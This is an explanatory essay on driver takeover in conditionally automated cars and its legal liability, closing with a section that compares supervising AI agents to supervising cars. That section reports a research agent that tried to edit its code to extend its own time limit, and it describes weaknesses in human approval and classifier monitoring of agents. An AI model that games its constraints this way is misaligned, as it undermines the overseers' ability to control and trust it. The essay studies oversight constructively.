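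Making drivers responsible once the transition period ends is fair only if the period is long enough for the people who use the car. A period based on average takeover times would make the slowest drivers responsible before they could act. Drivers cannot make themselves react faster, but the government and the company can allow them more time.

China's draft chapter on automated driving does not mention takeover requests. Read literally, it makes the manufacturer responsible for violations as long as the system stays active, even if the driver has ignored a takeover request for a minute. That gives manufacturers a strong reason to build cars that can stop safely, but it places no responsibility on a standby driver who could easily have responded. The Ministry of Public Security would write detailed rules on handling violations, which could address this problem.

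### After the driver takes over

A driver can take control too late to avoid a crash. Suppose an automated car drifts towards a lorry in the next lane, the driver grabs the wheel, and the vehicles collide a second later. She was controlling the car at impact, but the automated system had created the danger.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a driver who has just taken back control remains immune if an offence results from something the car did while she was the user-in-charge, unless her own driving afterwards also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This fits the evidence that drivers need time to recover control after their first input. But the law compares her with a careful driver "in the circumstances", so a court would have to decide how much allowance to make for someone who was reading two seconds earlier.

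In Germany, the driver would be liable for compensation unless she proved that she had taken proper care, although the keeper's insurer would pay the victim either way. Under the Chinese draft, the ordinary rules apply again once the system is off, with no exception for danger that the system left behind.

The same difference matters if a system switches itself off half a second before impact. Yicai reports that the industry expects regulators will have to settle this case. If responsibility depended only on whether the system was on at impact, a manufacturer could escape it by designing the system to switch off early. The British rule avoids this by basing responsibility on what caused the offence. The authorisation also determines when the system counts as switched off, so the manufacturer cannot choose a moment that suits it. In Germany, a car whose system switched off without sufficient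 warning would not meet the legal requirements for automated driving, which would help the driver's defence and a claim against the manufacturer.

### When the driver and the car are both at fault

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI in 2026. Legal Daily describes four rules in it that concern cars:

- Ordinary traffic and civil law governs compensation after crashes involving automated or driver-assistance systems.
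- If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim can claim from the manufacturer or seller without proving that either was negligent.
- If a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with the driver's fault to cause the same harm, the victim can claim from both.
- If a manufacturer or seller misleads consumers about what the automation can do, they can claim from it.

A lawyer interviewed by the newspaper illustrates the third rule with a driver who falls asleep with his hands off the wheel, in a car that fails to sound the alarm it should have. The court would divide the compensation according to each side's fault and contribution to the crash. If 1 million yuan remained unpaid after insurance and the court assigned 60% to the driver and 40% to the manufacturer, the driver would owe 600,000 yuan and the manufacturer 400,000.

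Dividing liability between the driver and the manufacturer holds both responsible when both could have prevented the harm, as the jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The victim still bears some risk. If each side owes only its own share and the driver can't pay, the victim doesn't receive the driver's 600,000 yuan.

The third rule, as Legal Daily describes it, covers cars with driver assistance. It does not expressly cover a standby driver who ignores a takeover request in a Level 3 car with defective brakes. The other rules would allow claims against both the driver and the manufacturer, but a court would first have to decide what the driver had done wrong, given that he or she was allowed to look away.

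The opinion concerns compensation, so it does not reduce the driver's criminal responsibility. In the case of the drunk man who slept in the passenger seat, the court held that he was still the driver because his Level 2 system could only assist him. Manufacturers can also commit crimes. The former prosecutor mentions serious false advertising and selling products that breach safety standards, with grave consequences. The second crime carries up to five years in prison.

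### Proof that the manufacturer holds

Applying any of these rules requires knowing what the car was doing. If the commuter says the car never signaled her to take over but its records show that it did, her word will count for little.

Germany requires a Level 3 car to record its position, when the automation was on and any takeover requests. These records can show whether the driver had 4 seconds or 10 to take over, but they are much less useful for showing why the car failed to recognise a lorry, which an insurer needs to prove against the manufacturer. The rules for Level 4 cars are broader. Keepers of these cars must store 13 categories of data, including software status and commands sent to the car from outside, and injured people can demand the data they need for a claim.

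To claim immunity in Britain, the driver has to prove that she was the user-in-charge. She must also prove that no transition period had ended, unless she argues that the car breached the relevant conditions of its authorisation. If she argues this, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. The car's records should contain the first two facts, but she may depend on the company to obtain them. The Act creates a framework for companies to collect and provide information, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*. Unless that framework gives drivers prompt access, an innocent driver could lose her immunity because the company holds the evidence she needs.

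The Chinese draft puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has the data. If a manufacturer thinks that a violation had nothing to do with the automated system, it must prove this. Police can also retrieve the car's data after a crash, and manufacturers must cooperate. However, the manufacturer's burden of proof applies only to violations, so a victim who seeks compensation for a defective car must still prove that the defect existed and caused the crash.

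Drivers in China today have good reason to preserve evidence quickly. A lawyer at the carmaker Geely advises them in Legal Daily to save their dashboard camera footage, then ask the manufacturer to preserve its records of whether the system was on and whether it issued a takeover request. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the records, drivers can ask the authorities or a court to compel it.

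A new EU directive on defective products should make claims against manufacturers easier. It expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In May, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported that Germany's version was still a ministry draft.

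## The case for skipping conditional automation

Even if responsibility for a late takeover can be divided more fairly by law, a driver who has been reading will not be ready any sooner. Some carmakers and engineers have therefore proposed skipping Level 3. People would keep driving, with assistance, until the car could do everything itself within its operational design domain. The result would be a dual-mode car that never relies on the driver in automated mode but that she could still choose to drive.

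BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew their Level 3 systems in 2026, and Mercedes plans to go straight to Level 4. These decisions resemble the proposal to skip Level 3, but both companies replaced their Level 3 systems with more capable Level 2 systems, which need a supervising driver.

### Google, Ford and Volvo

Google came to this view after trials with its own staff. In 2012 and 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways, and told them to watch the road throughout. John Krafcik, who ran Google's successor company Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that some had napped, put on make-up or used their phones. People who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over. Google stopped developing features that needed a driver to step in and concentrated on driverless cars.

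In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021. Ford's technical chief, Raj Nair, told Bloomberg a few months later that even trained engineers came to trust the test cars and stopped paying attention.

Volvo's plan came closest to the dual-mode proposal because it concerned private cars that people could also drive themselves. Trent Victor, a safety researcher at the company, told The Verge in 2016 that Volvo considered Level 3 unsafe and would skip it. If the driver did not respond, Volvo's car would stop by itself.

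Google's employees and Ford's engineers had the job of supervising the car, as a Level 2 driver does, whereas a Level 3 driver gets a warning before having to take over. Their lapses are therefore evidence against Level 2 at least as much as against Level 3, and anyone who skips Level 3 because of them has as much reason to be wary of Level 2.

Heikoop and colleagues come close to proposing that Level 3 (conditional automation) be skipped. They ask designers to reconsider the driver's role as a fallback and to reorder the levels around what people do badly. Automation would start with tasks people find hard, such as parallel parking, and move on to easier ones. They acknowledge that tasks people find hard are often hard to automate too. The Dutch driving examiners went further and recommended abolishing both Level 3 and Level 4, which would also rule out the Level 4 cars that are supposed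 to replace Level 3.

### The argument in steps

The argument for skipping Level 3 can be set out like this:

1. A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road.
2. The car still relies on her when it reaches some of its limits or fails.
3. As the automation improves, she trusts it more and practises less, so she becomes less able to take over.
4. If the car can make itself safe without her, it does not need to rely on her. If it cannot, it should not let her look away.
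5. Designers should therefore either keep her driving or build a car that never relies on her.

Heikoop and colleagues support the third step by counting what drivers must be able to do. The count falls steeply at Level 3 but returns to its full size at a takeover request. They conclude that the driver must then do more than she can intend, let alone perform, so the tracking condition fails. They also think that designers, or perhaps control-room operators, are better candidates than drivers for the tracing condition. They write that higher automation calls for "a transition of responsibility" rather than a transition of control. But the takeover experiments show that many people do respond to takeover requests in time.

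The argument depends most on its fourth step, which does not fit all real cars equally well. SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not require the car to have its own fallback. UN Regulation 157 does, so a car approved under it relies on the driver much less than the argument requires, although it may still need the driver after some severe failures. The argument is therefore strong against Level 3 as SAE International defines it, but weaker against the systems that Europe has approved.

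### The unsafe valley

Frank Flemisch and colleagues named the problem in the third step in a 2017 book chapter, *Uncanny and Unsafe Valley of Assistance and Automation*. "Uncanny" comes from robotics, where people find almost-human robots more disturbing than crude ones. In cars, a little automation makes driving safer, and so would automation that never needed a person. The valley is the unsafe range between the two, where the automation is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but not good enough to drive without them.

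The valley appears if drivers get worse faster than the car gets better. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| Car | Situations per 100,000 km that need the driver | Share she fails to handle | Crashes per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assistance | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Good automation | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Very good automation | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Automation that never relies on her | 0.05 that the car cannot handle | 100%, because she has no role | 0.05 |

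Good automation needs the driver to take over a tenth as often as basic assistance does, but the driver fails to do so 50 times as often, so crashes rise fivefold. In the last row, the car has to fail less than once in a million kilometres to match the crash rate of basic assistance.

With other figures, there would be no valley. If the driver of the good automation failed in only 0.5% of situations, there would be 0.05 crashes per 100,000 km, half as many as with basic assistance. A takeover request and a dependable fallback both reduce the share of situations that end badly, so a well-designed Level 3 car might avoid the valley. Flemisch and colleagues offered their curve as a first sketch, not a measurement. Placing a particular car on it would require counting the situations that need a driver and the failures on real roads.

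### How a driver would take over from a car that does not need her

In a dual-mode car whose automated mode never relies on the driver, the car offers her control and she can refuse. Suppose the commuter is asleep on the motorway as her exit approaches:

1. Five kilometres before the exit, or three minutes at 100 km/h, the car wakes her and asks whether she wants to drive.
2. If she does, she sits up, takes the wheel and watches the road. The car keeps driving until she has done this for, say, 30 seconds.
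3. The car hands over on a quiet stretch, with no hazard ahead.
4. If she refuses, stays asleep or fails the check, the car drives to a service area and parks. She can start from a standstill when she is ready.

Thirty seconds is much longer than the time budget in most takeover experiments, and a driver who needs a minute can take it without endangering anyone.

The difference from Level 3 is greatest when something goes wrong:

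| Event | Level 3 car | Car whose automated mode never relies on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The lane markings stay missing | Issues a takeover request while moving | Drives slowly to a safe place and offers control there |
| A main sensor fails | Issues a takeover request at once | Uses duplicate equipment to reach a safe place |
| The driver is unconscious | Waits for her, then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | Parks, as it would for any driver who did not want to take over |
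| The driver suddenly grabs the wheel | May hand over once it has checked her attention | Treats this as a request and finishes its current manoeuvre first |

These transfers require the operational design domain to contain a safe stopping place wherever it ends. A system that works only on the main carriageway of a motorway does not meet this requirement unless it can also use service areas or refuges. If fog comes down between exits, the car has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. The manufacturer must therefore make the car start looking for one well before conditions reach the limit of what it can handle. This makes the domain smaller, the car more expensive, or both.

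Delaying a transfer after a sudden grab at the wheel also holds back drivers who have correctly seen a danger. The design doesn't stop drivers from losing their skills either. Heikoop and colleagues call Level 3 a possible "point-of-no-return", after which the person in the car is almost completely unable to resume manual control. If so, even a gradual return to lower automation could be hazardous. The commuter who starts from a standstill has time to wake up but is still out of practice. Heikoop and colleagues add that Level 4 cars will probably work only in narrow domains for the foreseeable future. Their owners would then still do much of their own driving, which should slow the loss of skill.

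### Does Level 3 provide useful experience?

Defenders of Level 3 can reply that manufacturers learn from it what they need to know for Level 4. Mercedes presented its own system, Drive Pilot, in this way. It at first worked only up to about 60 km/h. Markus Schäfer, then the company's technology chief, said in CAR magazine's *Markus Schäfer interview* that the authorities wanted to observe the system at that speed. He told Popular Science, in *This new Mercedes self-driving system*, that Mercedes also wanted to see how it performed. The German authorities later approved 95 km/h, so the gradual approach did lead to a wider domain.

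Some of this experience is valuable for Level 4. A manufacturer finds out how its sensors and software perform when nobody has to watch the road, and an authority learns how to approve such a car. But the lessons about takeovers are mostly useful for building more Level 3 cars. A company can also test Level 4 software with professional safety drivers, as Uber did, although the crash in Tempe shows that this can be dangerous too. And a system that few people buy or switch on collects little data.

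### Are slow, narrow systems safe enough?

A better defence is that the cars on sale avoided the conditions in which takeovers are hardest. They drove themselves in motorway traffic jams. If a car waits 10 seconds after a takeover request and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 201 metres before stopping from 60 km/h, 351 metres from 95 km/h and 524 metres from 130 km/h. Because other vehicles in a jam are also slow, a car that stops in its lane there is much less likely to be hit at high speed.

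A reporter for Good Morning America tried Drive Pilot in 2023. During a takeover request, the beeping grew louder, the seat belt tugged at her shirt, and she had 10 seconds to take control. This was one person's demonstration drive, with no apparent emergency, but it illustrates how different such a request is from having to react to a crash blocking the lane at 130 km/h.

This defence applies only while the system stays narrow. Customers wanted to use it at ordinary motorway speeds. Higher speeds and more types of road would make the system more useful, but also make takeovers harder and a bad stop more dangerous. A manufacturer could offset these risks with a better fallback, which would bring the car closer to Level 4.

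### Waiting for Level 4

Skipping a level is harder than announcing a plan to do so. Ford closed its Level 4 venture, Argo AI, in 2022 and moved the money to Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Volvo had hoped to sell a Level 4 car by about 2021 but missed that date. Fortune (2024) reported that Schäfer expected Mercedes to offer Level 4 to consumers by 2030. His successor now expects production to start after 2030.

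Waymo's robotaxis show that Level 4 works, but a private car has no depot for sensor inspections and no staff to rescue it. Cost is another obstacle. Scholz, in *Mercedes-Benz is Working on Fully Autonomous Private Cars*, calls Level 4 in a private car "extremely expensive". According to CarExpert, Mercedes chief executive Ola Källenius said that it could go into cars costing $80,000 to $100,000 at first, and that the rest of the world would have to wait until deep into the 2030s.

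The long wait is an argument for Level 3 only if Level 3 is safer than what people would drive in the meantime. Its benefit is uncertain compared with driving by hand with emergency braking, but it may well be a better choice than supervising a Level 2 system.

### Is Level 2 worse?

In the same traffic jam with the same driver, a Level 3 car should usually be safer than a Level 2 car, because its safety does not depend on the driver noticing every hazard the system misses. Nobody can yet make that comparison for fast motorway driving, because neither BMW nor Mercedes has offered Level 3 at 130 km/h.

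Källenius also described what Mercedes would sell in the meantime: "We will have level two systems that will feel like level four systems." The driver would remain responsible, though the car could do almost everything. This comes close to describing the bottom of Flemisch's valley, because a car that feels like Level 4 encourages the driver to relax when a Level 2 system still needs her to stay attentive.

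A consistent version of the proposal would therefore limit Level 2 as well. Drivers might keep steering with the car's help, or the car might take over only briefly, in emergencies, until a manufacturer could offer a mode that never relied on the driver. Few carmakers would welcome this, because it would remove systems customers are now buying.

### What the carmakers did

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, charging €5,000 to €7,000 for three years. Källenius had promised that drivers would win back time, which he called "possibly the most valuable currency bar none" (Fortune, 2021). BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, which cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h.

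In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only in clear daylight, on certain motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles per hour. Drivers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. In *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, Jacobs also reports a problem with the supply of lidar, the laser sensor the system used. Mercedes ended its contract with the supplier, Luminar, which later declared bankruptcy.

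The revised S-Class appeared in January 2026 without Drive Pilot. Mercedes described this at the time as a pause, and a spokesman said a system with much more benefit for customers would follow within two or three years. BMW dropped its system from the revised 7 Series in the spring, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validation and weak interest, S&P Global reports.

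By November, Mercedes had gone further. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told the American magazine Road & Track that a company that launches too early may have to go back and find out what customers want. Mercedes would rather work on Level 4 than spend several more years on a slightly better Level 3 system. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the interview in detail in *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进得“太超前”*. Mercedes already has S-Class prototypes on public roads in Abu Dhabi as Level 4 robotaxis, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). It is also adopting Nvidia computers to help it reach Level 4 (Anderson, 2026, *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia*).

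BMW has not made the same decision. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that the company would return to Level 3 if it could sell it at a profit. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, confirms that development continues.

China moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox. The Changan could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Companies chosen for a pilot scheme would operate the cars, so ordinary buyers could not use the systems straight away. Level 3 is easiest to defend under such narrow conditions. The scheme could show how the systems perform, but it will show less about how private owners respond to takeover requests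 after months of use.

### Why the withdrawals do not confirm the safety argument

The German makers gave commercial reasons for withdrawing their systems. They did not report that drivers had failed to take over, and the systems may have been quite safe at the speeds they allowed. The lack of such reports does not prove that the systems were safe, because a company has little to gain from saying that a product it has just sold is dangerous. But the withdrawals would make sense on commercial grounds even if every driver had responded perfectly.

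BMW now offers customers its new Motorway Assistant in place of its Level 3 system. In the iX3, the package that includes it costs €1,450 instead of €6,000, and the assistant works up to 130 km/h instead of 60. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW can offer it in 60 countries under the UN rules for driver assistance. For Level 3, each country must first write the UN rules into national law, and S&P Global names only a few that have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

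S&P Global gives liability as a main reason for the difference, since a Level 2 driver remains responsible. This explanation simplifies the law, because German law does not just transfer a Level 3 driver's responsibility to the manufacturer. Manufacturers still have an incentive to favor Level 2, which works against the safety argument. They can sell a car that depends on constant human attention more cheaply, in more countries and with less legal exposure than one that monitors the road itself and lets the driver look away.

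Level 3 may still succeed despite the withdrawals. S&P Global expects Level 2 systems to spread much faster until 2030, but thinks cheaper sensors and better software will make later Level 3 cars more viable. If that forecast is right, carmakers will have postponed Level 3 rather than skipped it.

Mercedes is planning a real jump past conditional automation, but its drivers will have to supervise for years first. Its new door-to-door system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles junctions, traffic lights and lane changes. Hogan, in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, was impressed by it on a 25-minute ride through San Francisco. Most American customers will get the system in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. On Burzer's timetable, they will have to supervise it for at least three years before they can buy a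 Mercedes that does not need supervision.

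## What handover in cars teaches about human oversight of AI systems

Many people now supervise AI agents roughly as drivers supervise automated cars. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out by running commands, editing files or using websites. Somebody has to watch it, approve its riskier steps or check the result. Several writers have compared that person with a driver, and the comparison fits some parts of the job much better than others.

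### Authors who make the comparison

Krikorian (2026), a former head of Uber's self-driving division, describes in *My Self-Driving Car Crash* how his own Tesla hit a wall in Full Self-Driving mode. He infers that people learn to stop checking a system that almost always works, whether it drives or writes. He adds that a car's failure is obvious at once, but people may discover a chatbot's mistake only after they have sent the email or released the code.

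In *the most important number*, Dan Davies uses the example of cars to question a common business plan, in which AI produces most of the output and a knowledgeable person checks it. He argues that checking takes little brainpower but exhausts attention. The number in his title is how many words a manager can check in a day without their mind wandering. Davies doesn't know what that number is, and he expects companies to convince themselves that their own staff can exceed it.

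*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from Bainbridge's ironies of automation. It concludes that supervising agents wears away the attention and skill that supervision requires, and that developers should give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue mainly from aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off, and the startled crew stalled an aircraft they could have flown. Autor and Manyika blame the abrupt handback and the pilots' lack of recent practice. Where a person must remain the last safeguard, they want tools that keep that person actively involved in the task. Their example is the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Airlines have had fewer tail strikes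 and burst tyres when pilots land with this display than when the aircraft lands automatically. Their approach resembles the proposal to keep people driving until a car no longer needs them.

### Watching an agent work

A driver supervising an automated car and a person supervising an AI agent both have to notice problems without a warning. The software company Tessl therefore places coding agents at Level 2, and calls the constant supervision exhausting.

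*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review revealed a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. The paper also describes a 2024 test of a research agent from Sakana AI. When the agent's experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished result could have missed this.

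Some researchers argue that a supervisor needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, have control over it and have time to intervene. A pause button is little use to somebody who can't tell when to press it. They also expect reliable agents to be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. The fieldwork supports the point about hidden mistakes but does not measure how often supervisors miss them.

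The supervisor of an AI agent is worse off than a driver in one respect, because she mostly sees text, including the agent's own account of its work, whereas a driver who looks up can see a lorry ahead for herself. The agent also produces text faster than the supervisor can read it.

Developers partly compensate by doing more in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers configured agents to prevent particular mistakes and revised plans with the agents before letting them start. A Level 2 driver can do little in advance beyond choosing the route and deciding when to switch the system on.

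### Being asked to approve

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

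Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people would catch a harmful command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts give this breakdown:

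| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were most needed for the commands that the classifier missed, but they rejected only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

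Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

The comparison between people and the classifier has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own work. The published results also omit false alarms, even though a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how long testers spent on each prompt, so nobody can tell whether they misjudged the command or never read it. Still, missing 86% of clearly dangerous commands is a poor result for human review, however good the classifier is.

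Records of real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. These users resemble the Tesla drivers who hung weights on the steering wheel, though they have a better reason. Anthropic estimates that the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 decisions would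 take an hour and 40 minutes.

A takeover request means that the driving system has reached a limit. An AI agent on manual approval asks for permission whether or not anything is wrong, so its user learns to treat the prompts as false alarms.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so people seem to engage more with larger questions. This suggests that they would think more carefully if they were asked about fewer, more important decisions. The rejection rate doesn't show that users catch dangerous plans, since they may reject many plans as a matter of taste.

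### A request in the middle of the night

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move an online shop's orders to a new database while the shop is closed from midnight to 6:00. At 2:10, after copying the orders, the agent pauses and asks her to approve switching the shop to the new database and deleting the old one.

The time budget ends when further waiting would do harm. Reopening the shop with the old database takes ten minutes, so the agent can wait until 5:50. That gives her 220 minutes, compared with the 7 seconds common in takeover experiments.

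She could press "approve" within three seconds of seeing the message. Like a driver's first touch of the wheel, this would not show that she understood the situation. To decide properly, she has to reconstruct what the agent has been doing:

| What she needs to know | What would tell her |
|---|---|
| Which database the command would delete | The full command, including the server's name |
| Whether the copy is complete | The number and total value of the orders in each database |
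| Whether anything else uses the old database | A list of programs that have recently connected to it |
| Whether she could undo the deletion | A backup that somebody has successfully restored |
| Whether the agent has kept to the plan | A log of its actions since she approved the plan |

If this takes her 20 minutes, she must start by 5:30. The agent could save her time by including the answers in its request, but she would need to know that they came from the databases and not just from the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers take shortcuts in this kind of checking, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

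If she hasn't replied by 5:50, the safe default is to reopen the shop with the old database, delete nothing and leave the new copy for her to inspect in the morning. Refusing the step and doing nothing else would keep the shop closed, which would be like a car stopping in a live lane.

The agent should also have asked separately about switching databases and deleting the old one. The switch is easy to reverse until customers place new orders, but the deletion may be permanent and can wait a week.

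Some tools already have a default for unanswered requests. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, when a script runs Claude Code without setting a permission mode, the software denies any action that needs approval unless it was allowed in advance. That default would protect the old database but would not reopen the shop. Whoever sets up the task has to specify what a safe stop means for it, as an engineer does when designing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

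### Keeping the skill to check

*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) describes a hypothetical car that hands control to its owner once in 15,000 miles. The owner would get little practice, driving perhaps 50 times in a lifetime, each time in a situation too difficult for the car. A reader's comment on the post extends the worry to people who build software with AI and cannot repair it themselves.

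Mitchell and colleagues review research that links sustained use of AI to fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. One study they cite found less brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This is indirect evidence about people who supervise AI, because writing an essay with help differs from judging whether a command is safe. Warnings that drivers will lose skill are also older and more common than measurements of that loss.

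A standby driver has at least passed a driving test, but someone who learns programming with an AI agent may never learn to find faults without it. Mitchell and colleagues add that even experts rely too much on agents just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language.

Skilled people also need to know when to overrule the system. Autor and Manyika describe a 2024 study of radiologists using a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but in the sentence they quote, the researchers claim only that it did not improve on average.

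### Blame

Passi and Singh apply Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to people who use agents, because these users may remain accountable for results without being able to see how the agent reached them. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask before consequential actions, but the testers who approved dangerous commands had also been asked first.

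Blaming a reviewer can nevertheless be fairer than blaming a driver. Krikorian mentions a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer could have looked up each case before filing, whereas a driver may have only a second to prevent a crash.

This argument weakens as the workload grows. An employee who approves a harmful command after 200 harmless ones had time to read that command, but she may not have had time to read them all and finish her work. Whoever set the workload then shares the blame, as Uber did when it left a single operator to watch its test car. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight duties only to people who are given the time, training, authority and expertise to carry them out.

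IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation has moved human error in road accidents earlier instead of ending it. With AI agents, the earlier error may be a developer's decision to let the software delete things it never needed to touch.

### Where the comparison fails

Most AI agents can pause until their users respond, whereas a car travelling at 100 km/h cannot wait while its driver thinks. Reaction time, a major subject of driving research, therefore matters little for overseeing an agent unless an outside event sets a deadline, and the user's attention and understanding matter more.

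A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, whereas nobody can undo a collision, so it is reasonable to let an AI agent finish some tasks and check them afterwards. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation, so later checks would not count as control. Such checks also come too late to prevent a payment or the leak of a customer list.

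Agents are at a disadvantage because they lack a clear operational design domain. A motorway system can detect that it is leaving the motorway, but developers build agents to be flexible, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures in advance. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything else, is only a partial substitute, because it limits what the agent can damage but does not indicate which tasks the agent can do well.

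*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. SAE International's levels of driving automation specify who must act when the system fails or reaches its limits. An observer of an AI agent would also need to know this to tell whether she can safely look away.

One person may also supervise several agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed, but he goes back to approving individual steps when the work affects other teams. If four agents each asked 15 questions an hour and each question took a minute to understand, understanding them all would take the whole hour.

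Waymo shows that one person can support many machines under the right conditions. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty for some 2,000 cars, or one for every 29. The cars find a safe place to stop before they ask for help, and the staff advise them without driving them. One person could similarly support many AI agents if each agent reached a safe stopping point before asking for help.

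Level 2 automation by definition requires a person to supervise the car, but software can share the work of supervising an AI agent. Anthropic's classifier does this, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This leaves them with the hardest cases, as Bainbridge would have predicted, but they may review these more carefully if they no longer have to approve hundreds of trivial ones.

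### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and systems in certain regulated products, covered by Annex I. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands. Cars are subject to separate vehicle-approval law.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

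- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the article's starting date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

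The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain. Experience with cars suggests that awareness will not be enough. Krikorian had managed a team that trained drivers to intervene, and he still came to trust his car too much. A company would probably help its overseers more by reducing the number of trivial approvals than by warning them about bias.

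For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A second check helps less than it seems if both people are inattentive. If each person caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and they missed errors independently, together they would catch only 25%.

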